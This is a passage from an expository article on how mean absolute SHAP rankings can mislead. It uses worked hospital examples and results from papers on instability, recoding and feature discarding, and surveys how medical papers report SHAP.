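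The average uses absolute values because positive and negative SHAP values would otherwise cancel. In the two-feature model of old age and high lactate, the four kinds of patient are equally common. Their SHAP values are 0.20, 0.10, −0.20 and −0.10 for age, and 0.25, −0.25, 0.15 and −0.15 for lactate. Both sets average to zero. This always happens when features are independent, because SHAP values are measured relative to the average prediction. Signed averages therefore can't rank the features. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.15 for age and 0.20 for lactate.

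Dropping the signs also breaks additivity. The two averages add up to 0.35, but the average size of the gap between the prediction and the baseline is 0.225. (The baseline is also 0.35, by coincidence.) Someone could divide 0.20 by 0.35 and report that lactate accounts for 57% of the model's predictions, but 0.35 is not the total of any quantity in the predictions.

### Direction

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for everyone not taking a certain drug. For patients on the drug, it predicts 50% if they have kidney disease and 10% if they don't. Half of patients take the drug, half have kidney disease, and the two are independent. Taking the drug therefore raises the prediction by 20 points for the half of patients with kidney disease and lowers it by 20 points for the other half.

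The drug's SHAP value is 5 points in size in every row. Adding the drug before kidney disease leaves the expected risk at 30%, because the rise and the fall cancel. Adding it second moves the expected risk by 10 points, and the average of 0 and 10 is 5. A drug that raised everyone's predicted risk by 10 points, or one that lowered everyone's by 10, would also score 5, so a reader of the bar chart can't tell the three drugs apart.

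A beeswarm plot restores some of the information lost in averaging. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, drew both charts for a model of deaths among 14,407 Americans, and only the beeswarm showed that the model gave men a higher risk than women. For the drug above, the beeswarm would have red dots on both sides of zero, showing the reader that the effect varies, but the reader would need a dependence plot to find out that kidney disease is responsible.

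Some cancelling happens within a row, before any averaging. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) points out that a SHAP value combines a feature's own effect with its share of the interactions, and that the two can have opposite signs. The paper uses the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. If each feature is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability, then when x₁ is +1 and x₂ is −1, the first feature's own effect is +1 and its half of the interaction is −1, so its SHAP value is zero. It is also zero when both features are −1. But switching x₁ from −1 to +1 while x₂ stays at −1 changes the output from 0 to −2.

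Half the rows therefore add nothing to the first feature's score, which is 1. One remedy in the paper is to add the absolute values of the parts instead, which would double the score to 2.

### Rare features

A feature can matter enormously to a few patients and still rank near the bottom. Take a yes/no marker in a linear model, with coefficient b on the log-odds scale and present in a share p of patients. Its SHAP value is b times its distance from the average, which is p, so it is b(1 − p) in patients who have it and −bp in patients who don't. Weighting the two sizes by how common each group is gives

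$$I = p\,|b|(1-p) + (1-p)\,|b|\,p = 2|b|\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose a marker has b = 3, which multiplies the odds of death by about 20, and 1% of patients have it. Its averaged score is 2 × 3 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.059. A second feature has b = 0.2, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2, but half of patients have it, so it scores 0.10 and ranks higher. But in the chart of a patient with the rare marker, the marker's bar is 2.97 long and the common feature's is 0.10.

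The order depends on the kind of average. *CIMLA* (2023), which presents a method for inferring causal networks, squares the SHAP values, averages them and takes the square root. SHAP's software can also sort features by their largest value in any row. The three summaries rank the two features as follows:

| Summary of the SHAP values | Rare marker | Common feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean absolute | 0.059 | 0.10 |
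| Root mean square | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Largest absolute value | 2.97 | 0.10 |

Squaring gives more weight to large values, which is enough to put the rare marker first. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page notes that the default order favours "broad average impact" over rare but large effects, and shows how to sort by the maximum instead. But sorting by the maximum lets one odd patient put a feature at the top.

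In the mortality model that Lundberg and colleagues studied, many medical tests had a long tail of high SHAP values for a small number of people, and the tails always pointed towards higher risk. The researchers infer that there are many ways to die unusually early and few ways to live unusually long. They warn that features with low overall importance can be extremely important for particular people.

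The feature ranked last by mean absolute SHAP can still have the longest bar in one person's chart, which goes against the natural expectation that an overall ranking reflects single cases. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, imagine the opposite case, a loan model that treats age as crucial overall but irrelevant for every individual borrower, which they say would be confusing. Mean absolute SHAP rules out that case, because a positive average requires a non-zero value in at least one row.

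### Other patients

The prevalence p depends on the data, so the same model can rank features differently in another hospital. Suppose a specialist hospital adopts the model unchanged, and 10% of its patients have the rare marker. The marker's score rises from 0.059 to 2 × 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. The common feature is still present in half of patients and scores 0.10, so the marker now ranks above it.

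The 0.54 figure holds only if the specialist hospital uses its own patients as background data. If it keeps the first hospital's background data, the SHAP values are still 2.97 and −0.03, and averaging them over the new patients gives 0.32. A published ranking therefore depends on both the rows used to compute the SHAP values and the rows averaged over.

A single hospital contains different populations too, and a ranking for the whole dataset doesn't show whether feature importance differs between them. SHAP's bar plot can draw a separate bar for each group of rows, so a hospital could compare men with women or one ward with another. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) warns that relying on averages may be especially problematic when people use explanations to check a model for fairness.

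### A zero score for a feature that matters

Researchers also use these rankings to decide which features to set aside. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) list examples from the scientific literature, including a study of physiological ageing that picked out the top 20 of 48 variables and a study of wastewater treatment that picked 4 of 32 for closer analysis. They found that scientists mostly chose features to look at further and were careful about discarding the rest. They also proved that, under interventional SHAP, a score of zero does not make a feature safe to discard.

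Their counterexample has two features, and all the data points lie on a ring. The model's output on the ring clearly varies with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. To find such a model, they divided the plane into a grid of cells and gave the model one output per cell. SHAP values are linear in these outputs, so they could use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to search for outputs that made the model depend on the first feature as much as possible while keeping that feature's SHAP values at zero on the data.

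A grid of nine cells is enough to see how this works. Suppose a model predicts risk from sodium and calcium levels, and every patient in the dataset has exactly one abnormal level. The four possible kinds of patient are equally common. The table gives the model's predictions, with brackets around combinations that no patient has:

| | Low sodium | Normal sodium | High sodium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
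| Low calcium | (0.0) | 0.3 | (0.6) |
| Normal calcium | 0.4 | (0.3) | 0.2 |
| High calcium | (0.0) | 0.3 | (0.6) |

For real patients, the prediction depends only on sodium and is 0.4 if sodium is low, 0.3 if it is normal and 0.2 if it is high. The baseline is 0.3. A patient with low sodium and normal calcium has a prediction of 0.4. If sodium is revealed first, the software fills in calcium from the other patients. Half of them have normal calcium, which gives a prediction of 0.4, while a quarter have low calcium and a quarter have high calcium, which both give 0.0. The expected risk falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so sodium gets −0.1. If calcium is revealed first, the expected risk stays at 0.3, and adding sodium raises it to 0.4, so sodium gets +0.1. Sodium's SHAP value is the average of the two, which is zero.

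Calcium gets the whole 0.1, although it makes no difference to any real patient's prediction. The same steps give sodium a SHAP value of zero for the other three kinds of patient, so its mean absolute SHAP is zero, while calcium's is 0.05. This happens because the bracketed predictions never apply to a real patient, so they can be set to whatever values cancel the effect of sodium.

The cancelling is no longer possible if the SHAP value also has to be zero for the bracketed combinations. Write f(s, c) for the prediction at sodium level s and calcium level c, and v(s) and v(c) for the expected prediction when only one of them is known. If sodium's SHAP value is zero for every combination, the Shapley formula gives

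$$f(s,c) + v(s) = v(c) + v(\varnothing)$$

Averaging both sides over calcium, with each level weighted by how common it is, turns the left side into 2v(s) and the right side into a constant. So v(s) is the same for every sodium level, and it follows from the equation that f(s, c) depends only on calcium. This averaging is valid only if the equation holds for low sodium at every calcium level, including levels that no patient with low sodium has.

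Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this for any number of features. They define the extended support as the set of all combinations made by choosing each feature's value separately from the values in the data. A feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the model's output there does not depend on the feature.

Real scores are seldom exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small scores. It applies to models whose output lies between 0 and 1, such as a probability. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP is at most ε when computed and averaged over the extended data, then some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε, where d is the number of features.

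In practice, users can fix this by shuffling each column of the data separately before running SHAP. One patient's sodium then appears beside another's calcium, and the rows cover the extended support. Users then average the absolute SHAP values of the shuffled rows as usual. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for Kernel SHAP, with an extra error term for the limited sample. The guarantee holds even if Kernel SHAP's estimates are far from the true SHAP values.

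In the sodium example, shuffling raises sodium's score from 0 to 0.05. Calcium's score stays at 0.05, even though discarding it wouldn't change any real patient's prediction. So shuffling guards against discarding a feature that matters, but it can't identify every feature that is safe to discard. The shuffled scores also depend partly on predictions for patients who could not exist.

The bound is also loose. With 20 features and a score of 0.0001, it allows a mean squared error of 0.04, which is a typical error of 20 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that there are better ways to eliminate features and that their fix is for people who already use SHAP for this. They constructed their counterexamples deliberately, so it is unclear how often an important feature would get a near-zero score in a model trained on real data.

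### Influence and accuracy

Mean absolute SHAP measures how much a feature moves the predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate. Suppose the true risk is 0.6 for patients with high lactate and 0.2 for the rest, and half of patients have high lactate. A model learns these risks but also adds 0.1 if the patient's record number is odd and subtracts 0.1 if it is even. Lactate has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.20 and the record number has 0.10, although the model would be more accurate without the record number.

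Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from passengers' age, sex, ticket class and an arbitrary passenger ID. The ID received a sizeable SHAP score, but not a sizeable score under permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much accuracy falls on rows that the trees did not train on. In simulations where no feature was related to the outcome, SHAP scores were still higher for features with many distinct values, because these give the trees more chances to split on noise.

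Loecher regards these scores as biased and as violating the missingness axiom. That seems too strong, since the forest does use the passenger ID, and an explanation of the forest should include it. But the ranking would mislead a reader who takes it as a guide to what predicts survival.

Separating the training rows from the others did not solve the problem, but the ID's score vanished when Loecher used only rows that the trees had not seen and multiplied each SHAP value by the actual outcome, 0 or 1, before averaging. This multiplication takes account of the actual outcomes, which mean absolute SHAP ignores. Loecher's later paper, *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (2023), proposed "shrunk" SHAP scores, which also help detect which features a forest has overfitted.

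SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) builds the outcome into the definition. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, keep the Shapley formula but divide up the model's improvement in accuracy instead of one row's prediction:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

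Here Y is the actual outcome, f<sub>S</sub> is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, f<sub>∅</sub> is the model's average prediction, and ℓ is a loss, a penalty for wrong predictions such as the squared error. The value of a set of features is how much knowing them reduces the average loss.

Suppose the risks predicted by the earlier model of old age and high lactate are correct. Predicting 0.35 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.2275, and the full model gives 0.155, which leaves an improvement of 0.0725 to divide between the two features. Knowing only age reduces the error by 0.0225, and knowing only lactate reduces it by 0.04. Age therefore contributes 0.0225 if it is added first and 0.0325 if it is added second, which average to 0.0275. Lactate gets the other 0.045. These scores add up to the full improvement, so it is fair to say that lactate provides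 62% of the model's improvement over a constant guess.

In the model that uses the record number, SAGE gives lactate a score of 0.04 and the record number −0.01. The negative score means the record number makes the predictions worse on average. Covert and colleagues prove that SAGE scores under squared error are never negative when the model is the best possible predictor.

SAGE scores are also the signed averages of ordinary Shapley values computed on each row's loss. The signs are useful because a positive value always means a better prediction. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) similarly applies SHAP to the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, so the signed averages divide up one measure of the model's accuracy.

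Lundberg and colleagues used the same idea to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. Partway through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but a plot of the error attributed to the room 6 feature clearly showed when it began. They also found that a feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the error at first and later increased it, because technology and staffing had changed how long those procedures took. Mean absolute SHAP could not have shown that the feature had begun to increase the error, since it doesn't compare predictions with outcomes.

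Shapley effects are another global score, and they are easy to confuse with SAGE. They divide up the variance of the model's output, which measures how widely its predictions are spread:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr)$$

The value of a set of features is how much the expected prediction varies from patient to patient when only those features are known. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, trace the idea to Art Owen's 2014 work on computer simulations. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, stress that Shapley effects are never negative and one can read them as percentages of the variance, whereas a single row's SHAP values have no such clear meaning.

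For the correct model of age and lactate, Shapley effects equal the SAGE scores, 0.0275 and 0.045, but the two measures differ when the model is wrong. The record number gets a Shapley effect of +0.01, or 20% of the variance, because it spreads the predictions out. So Shapley effects measure influence on the output, as mean absolute SHAP does, and only SAGE measures usefulness. However, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses the name SAGE for the Shapley effect, which is based on the model's own output and not on the actual outcomes.

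Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional expectations, so, like conditional SHAP, it can credit a feature that the model ignores. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that a feature can therefore score highly even if removing it would not hurt the model's performance. Covert and colleagues' algorithm uses the interventional method instead, so its scores more closely reflect what the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that no global Shapley score is automatically a good way to select features, because the Shapley axioms do not guarantee that the highest-scoring features will work well together.

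### What a long bar establishes

A long bar is better evidence about the model than a short one. If a model does not use a feature, the feature's interventional SHAP value is zero in every row. A clearly non-zero average therefore means that the feature affects the model's output for some combination of inputs, though possibly only for combinations that no patient has. This makes the ranking useful for checking a model. For example, a developer who sees the record number ranked second knows that something went wrong in training.

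For an additive model, the length of a yes/no marker's bar is also the average difference that the marker makes between the predictions for two randomly chosen patients. The patients differ on the marker with probability 2p(1 − p), and when they do, it contributes a difference of |b| between their predictions. The product of the two is the marker's mean absolute SHAP value. The rare marker's low rank is correct by this measure, since only about 2% of pairs differ on it. This ranking suits a hospital manager who wants to know what separates high-risk from low-risk patients across the whole hospital, but a doctor treating someone with the marker needs that patient's own SHAP chart.

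## How SHAP rankings behave on real datasets

### Four rankings of the same model

In an early study, *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson and colleagues ranked the features of two models in four ways. One model used the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranks third by mean absolute SHAP, with a score of 0.73, compared with 0.43 for hours worked per week. But capital gain is among the three largest SHAP values for only 20% of the people in the data, while hours worked is among them for 34%. A minority of people with very large SHAP values for capital gain pull up its average, which is the opposite of what happened to the rare marker in the hospital example. Capital gain's third place would therefore mislead a reader who wants to know what drives most predictions.

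Capital loss ranks eighth by mean absolute SHAP but second by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values. A few people in the data have unusually large capital losses. A developer who saw only the ranking by mean absolute SHAP would have little reason to check whether those entries are errors.

The other model uses data from NHANES, an American health survey, to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both have a large range of SHAP values. When Okeson and colleagues left out the top and bottom 5% of values, only the white cell count still ranked high. It probably affects the predictions for a sizeable group of people, whereas a few outliers may explain the red cell count's large range.

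Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers in the summer of 2020, nine of whom had used SHAP. All ten used the ranking by mean absolute value in their work, for example to check that a model relied on sensible features or to explain the model to colleagues. Yet one called feature rankings "somewhat arbitrary", and others pointed out that the average can miss rare features with a large influence.

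Seven of the ten came back for a session of about an hour. They first saw the usual ranking with a beeswarm plot and dependence plots, and described what the model had learned and how they would debug it. Then they answered the same questions while looking at all four rankings. Five looked for features whose position changed between rankings. One had listed capital gain as influential, then realized that outliers were inflating its average. Another participant noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped values.

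The extra rankings left the participants less certain that they understood the model. The researchers had hoped for this, because the first answers had been too simple even though the beeswarm plots already showed how the SHAP values were spread out. But everyone saw the material in the same order, and any second look might have made them less certain. The researchers also did not test whether the second answers were more accurate. The participants worried most about time, since comparing four rankings takes longer than reading one.

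### Correlated features and retraining

All four rankings describe a single trained model. Training usually involves some randomness, such as in the choice of rows for each decision tree, so a second run gives a slightly different model. The second model's SHAP ranking can differ from the first's even when their predictions are nearly the same.

Correlated features make this likely. Suppose a tumour's perimeter and area have a correlation of 0.98, and both have been rescaled to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. One model's output is simply the perimeter, and another's is the area, so their predictions are nearly the same for every patient. If both measurements follow a normal distribution, the two versions of SHAP give these mean absolute scores:

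| | Feature the model uses | Feature it ignores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional SHAP | 0.80 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Perimeter comes first for one model and area for the other, whichever version the software uses. Each ranking is correct for its own model.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, explain how this happens in programs such as XGBoost, which build trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to split on perimeter, it captures part of the information that perimeter and area share. Both features become less useful to the next tree, but perimeter is slightly better at predicting the remaining errors, and this small advantage builds up over many trees.

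They tested this on simulated data containing groups of five features, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group. One method trained a single model with about 15,000 trees. The other trained separate models with about the same number of trees in total and averaged their SHAP values. The researchers repeated each method 50 times and measured the average rank correlation between runs, which is 1 if the features always come in the same order. It was 0.938 for the single model and 0.977 for the averaged models, so the single large model gave a less stable ranking.

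The difference can be much larger on real data. The Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset has 30 features measured from tissue samples, and 21 pairs of them have correlations above 0.9. The researchers tuned 30 models on this dataset and explained the best one, which is a common workflow. The rankings from repeated runs had an average correlation of only 0.376.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

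- It is faithful, meaning that one feature ranks above another whenever the model gives it more importance.
- It is stable, meaning that the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- It is complete, meaning that it has no ties.

The proof needs only two models that rank a pair of features, such as perimeter and area, in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one first, say perimeter. If the ranking is stable, it also puts perimeter first for the model that relies more on area, so it is not faithful to that model. The researchers also verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematics.

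The theorem nearly restates its premise, so its practical importance depends on how often retraining reverses the order of two features. Reversals hardly matter to someone who wants to understand one deployed model and has no plans to retrain it, but they matter more for a paper that names the key predictors of a disease, because such a claim is meant to hold beyond one run of the software.

Other results in the paper need stronger assumptions. The claim that the order of two correlated features is a coin toss holds if the features are interchangeable in the data and the training method treats them alike. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues also derive how far the first feature gets ahead. If two features have correlation ρ, the importance of the first should exceed that of the other by a factor of

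$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The formula assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, and it relies on an idealised count of those splits. At a correlation of 0.9, it gives a factor of 5.3, but the split counts in the researchers' simulations differed by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. The researchers describe these formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

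### How common the reversals are

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They ranked each model's features by mean absolute SHAP, using the same sample of up to 500 rows for all 20 models. For every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, they counted how many models ranked each feature higher. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) disagreed with the majority on at least one pair. By this definition, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable, as were six of nine health-related datasets in a separate check.

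The 68% figure counts datasets with a reversal anywhere in the ranking, even among features that barely matter, although the paper's introduction describes it as the share in which the most important feature changes. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could fail the test, which may partly explain why 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features were unstable, compared with 93% of the larger ones. The researchers regard 68% as an underestimate, because a test with 20 models can miss a pair that reverses slightly more than 10% of the time. But when a dataset has hundreds of pairs, a fairly stable pair can also cross the threshold by chance.

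For two correlated features to swap ranks from one model to another, they must also be close in importance. In the breast cancer data, worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98, and each ranked higher in about half of 50 models. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order reversed in only 2% of the models because one clearly matters more. In loan data from Lending Club, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much to the predictions. The researchers found no pairs with unstable rankings in that dataset.

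Some of the measured instability came from the test design. In the first breast cancer experiment, each model used a different split of the rows into training and test sets, and 162 of the 435 pairs were unstable. With the split fixed, the number fell to 102. If a developer also switches off all random sampling, XGBoost produces the same model every time it is trained on the same rows, so the ranking looks stable. When the researchers switched off random sampling but trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs were still unstable.

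Reversals can also affect what a lender tells an individual. In a simulated lending system with five correlated income features, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and looked at 6,602 rejected applicants. For 43% of them, the main reason for rejection depended on which model produced the explanation.

Other studies have found quite stable rankings. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), SHAP rankings for elite football had an average correlation of 0.99 between random forests trained with different seeds, and 0.91 between neural networks. But a high correlation over the whole list can hide disagreement at the top. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared several types of model on 47 features. Their full rankings had correlations between 0.83 and 0.98, largely because most features barely mattered in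 any of the models. The top-five lists of two models had an average overlap of 0.44, roughly equivalent to sharing three features. The models' accuracies differed by less than four percentage points.

The freight study also retrained each type of model. The average overlap between two top-five feature lists was 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests, and only 0.38 for a neural network. The neural network's top five features would therefore be a poor basis for a general claim about freight.

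### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train several models with different seeds and average their mean absolute SHAP scores. If perimeter is ahead in half of the models and area in the other half, their averages move closer together as more models are added. The averages are seldom exactly equal, so the researchers use a statistical test to decide when to report a tie:

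$$Z = \frac{|\bar{d}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

Here M is the number of models, d̄ is the average difference between the two features' scores, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If Z is below 1.96, the models do not give a clear order, and the two features should share a place in the ranking.

In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the rate of reversals within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Averaging helped less with the worst pair in the breast cancer data, where the rate fell from 45% for single models to 30% for averages of 25. It fell to zero for averages of 50, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had only 50 models to draw from. Their formula suggests that getting this pair's rate down to 5% would take about 120 models.

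In Caraker and colleagues' companion study, averaging across models chosen because they relied on different features raised the correlation between runs for the whole breast cancer ranking from 0.376 to 0.925. Averaging across models that differed only in their seed did nearly as well, at about 0.86.

The averaged ranking, though, describes what models of this kind tend to use, so it may place a feature high that the deployed model ignores. A hospital that wants to check its own model still needs that model's SHAP values, ideally with a note about which features could easily have swapped ranks.

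### Recoding a feature

Data preparation can also change a ranking. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to the log-odds for each year of age, and the people in the data are 30, 40, 50 and 60 in equal numbers. The average age is 45, so a 30-year-old has a SHAP value of −0.75 for age. If an analyst groups the ages into two bands and replaces each age with the middle of its band, 35 or 55, the average is still 45, but the 30-year-old's SHAP value shrinks to −0.50. Another feature with a value of 0.60 would then move ahead of age in that person's chart.

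In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used census data on 46,144 people in Virginia to study how grouping ages affects SHAP rankings. They trained a new income model for each way of grouping age and compared its SHAP values with those of a model that used exact ages. Age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings. Where it had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places. The researchers split features such as occupation into one column per category, which made the rankings longer and left more room for large moves.

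Those changes could have come from retraining, so Hwang and colleagues also kept the model fixed and recoded only the data given to it and to SHAP. For one person, grouping age into 12 bands moved it from first to fifth in the ranking. To show how a company could use this to hide its use of age from an auditor, the researchers searched for band boundaries that pushed age down the ranking. With the boundaries they found, the SHAP values still pointed to the model's original decision for at least 88% of people. In a second dataset, on public health insurance, combining White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero.

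A more recent test found much smaller changes in rank. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on the Adult data, kept it fixed, and grouped age into three, five or ten bands. Patel also reran SHAP on unchanged data to measure how much the results varied by chance. Across the 120 people tested, the typical change in age's SHAP value was between 2.4 and 59 times this random variation. But the median correlation between a person's old and new feature rankings was at least 0.979, and the top three features usually stayed the same.

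The two studies are compatible because they report different things. Hwang and colleagues highlight the largest changes in rank and the people for whom age ranked first, while Patel reports the typical person and uses only 12 features. Even in Patel's test, the coarsest grouping moved age by at least one place for 80% of people. Patel also proves that grouping ages in a fixed model gives exactly the same result as using grouped ages in the original model for both the person and the background data. SHAP is therefore correctly explaining a different input, and readers can tell only if the chart shows how age was coded.

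### Reporting more than a rank

Some researchers want to publish more information beside the ranking. In *ϕ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) take the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP and fit a linear regression on only those features to reproduce the model's predictions. For each feature, the table lists the SHAP score and rank, along with a regression coefficient, whose sign gives a direction, and a confidence interval. It also reports how much of the variation in the predictions the regression reproduces (its fidelity) and how much the coefficients change when the data are resampled.

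A feature can rank first by mean absolute SHAP and have a coefficient of zero if both extremes are dangerous, as with potassium in the earlier example. In 100 simulated datasets, about 56% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction. The table always showed the right sign for features with a simple linear effect, and it rarely showed a direction for features that had none.

Kim and colleagues also tried the table on seven real datasets, using random forests. Three of them show how the results can differ:

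| Dataset | Selected features with a clear direction | Fidelity | Stability of coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power plant output | 100% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Bicycle rentals | 64% | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| California house prices | 88% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

A stability of 1 would mean that resampling left the coefficients unchanged. For the power plant, a reader can safely summarise each feature as raising or lowering the prediction. The bicycle model is too irregular for such a summary, since the regression reproduces only 40% of the variation. The housing regression fits fairly well, but its coefficients depend heavily on which rows are in the sample.

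The table is incomplete for correlated features. Kim and colleagues resample the rows but keep the same trained model, so a high stability score does not rule out the reversals that Caraker and colleagues found after retraining. The confidence intervals also do not account for the fact that SHAP was used to choose the features. So far the method applies only to models that predict a quantity, which excludes most clinical risk scores.

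Uncertainty about the SHAP scores themselves is a separate problem. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that mean absolute SHAP was popular but had no method for calculating confidence intervals, and sets out to develop one. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) calculates how much SHAP values could change if the numbers stored in the trees were slightly different. Two features may then be impossible to order even though both clearly rank above a third, which gives a partial ranking much like the ties from averaging.

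A few applied papers report checks of this kind. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* ranked the features in each of 100 bootstrap samples drawn from its 165 training patients. It called a feature stable if it was in the top ten in at least 90% of the samples, kept its direction in at least 85%, and had a SHAP score that varied by less than 30%. The top five features, which included two blood markers of inflammation and tissue damage, stayed in the top five in at least 98 of the 100 samples.

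## How medical papers word their SHAP results

Checks like those in the pneumonia study seem to be rare. For *CLE-SH* (2024), Kim, Lee and Seo searched PubMed, a large index of medical papers, for work from one week in April 2024 that combined SHAP with machine learning. They found 38 papers and could read 33, only one of which applied any statistics to its SHAP values. Twenty-eight papers had a summary plot with the features in order of importance, but 27 had no dependence plot. Most papers that shortened the list of features stopped at a number such as 10 or 20 without giving a reason. Readers of such papers depend heavily on the text around the plot to know what the ranking means.

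### How often papers use SHAP and test it on people

Many medical prediction studies do not use SHAP. The counts below come from four reviews: *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* and *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*.

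| Field | Studies reviewed | With any explanation method | With SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery | about 190 | 56 | 26 |
| Palliative care | 121 | 61 | 9 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 169 | 16 | 7 |
| Healthy lifestyle | 65 | 22 | 21 |

Most palliative care studies that included explanations used feature-importance rankings other than SHAP. SHAP is becoming more common, however, and its use in lifestyle studies rose sharply in 2025.

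Few researchers test their explanations on readers. Of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, five mentioned explanations, two showed them to the people using the system, and none tested whether clinicians understood them. Only one of the five used SHAP. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, which covers the detection of cognitive decline from speech, found three studies that tested their explanations on users. For sepsis in intensive care, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found 64 studies with explanations, most often from SHAP. These studies usually presented one ranking for the whole dataset, and few connected it to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did.

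When a paper does test its SHAP explanations with readers, the test can be very small. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated the SHAP explanations, mostly favourably. These ratings measure how well the clinicians thought they understood the explanations, so they cannot show whether the clinicians read the charts correctly.

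### Counts of causal wording

No one appears to have counted how often medical papers give SHAP results a causal meaning. The closest audit, *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024), covers 181 business research papers that used SHAP or a similar method called LIME; 94% used SHAP. Human coders and a language model classified each paper, and the researchers settled disagreements. Of these papers, 42.5% treated an explanation of the model as evidence about the real outcome. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

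These figures cover both causal and non-causal claims. Wang and colleagues object to causal wording, such as saying that a feature has "a facilitative effect" on the outcome. They also object to the statement that people with larger SHAP values for a feature are more likely to have the outcome, which may well be true. In 81 simulated datasets with known answers, the explanations often matched the truth on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well, mainly because features were correlated.

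Medical papers overstated their results before SHAP existed. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* examined 128 abstracts and found overstatement in 84% of them, most often causal language. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* found overly strong words in 35 of 62 papers. Neither review covered SHAP, but a causal sentence about a SHAP plot may come as much from habits of medical writing as from SHAP itself.

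*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists three causal sentences about SHAP-type scores from published applied papers, but does not count how common such sentences are. According to one, raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. That is wrong in general, even as a description of the model.

### Five papers from 2026

Five clinical papers make quite different claims based on similar rankings. They are compared here because their wording differs, so they show that each wording occurs but not how common it is.

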